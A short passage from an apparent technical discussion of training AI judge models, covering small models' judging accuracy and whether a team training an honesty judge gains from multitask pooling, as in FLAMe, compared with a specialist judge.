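Model size is probably a smaller obstacle than it was. In *SLMJury* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model with no training as a judge reached 87.8% accuracy, less than two points below the best 14-billion-parameter model. This suggests that even small current models start with much of the skill that FLAMe had to learn, though it doesn't measure interference.

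The honesty team can meet most of these conditions. It can write the principle into every input, keep to one answer format, choose the weights using validation data and finish training on honesty labels. But it can't make its other eleven principles more closely related to honesty, and with 10,000 honesty comparisons it has less to gain from pooling than a team with a few hundred.

The team can also run comparison (d), which is missing from the FLAMe results. The broad training stage has added nothing for this use if the broadly trained judge does no better than the specialist, after its final tuning on honesty, on pairs where honesty conflicts with the other principles.
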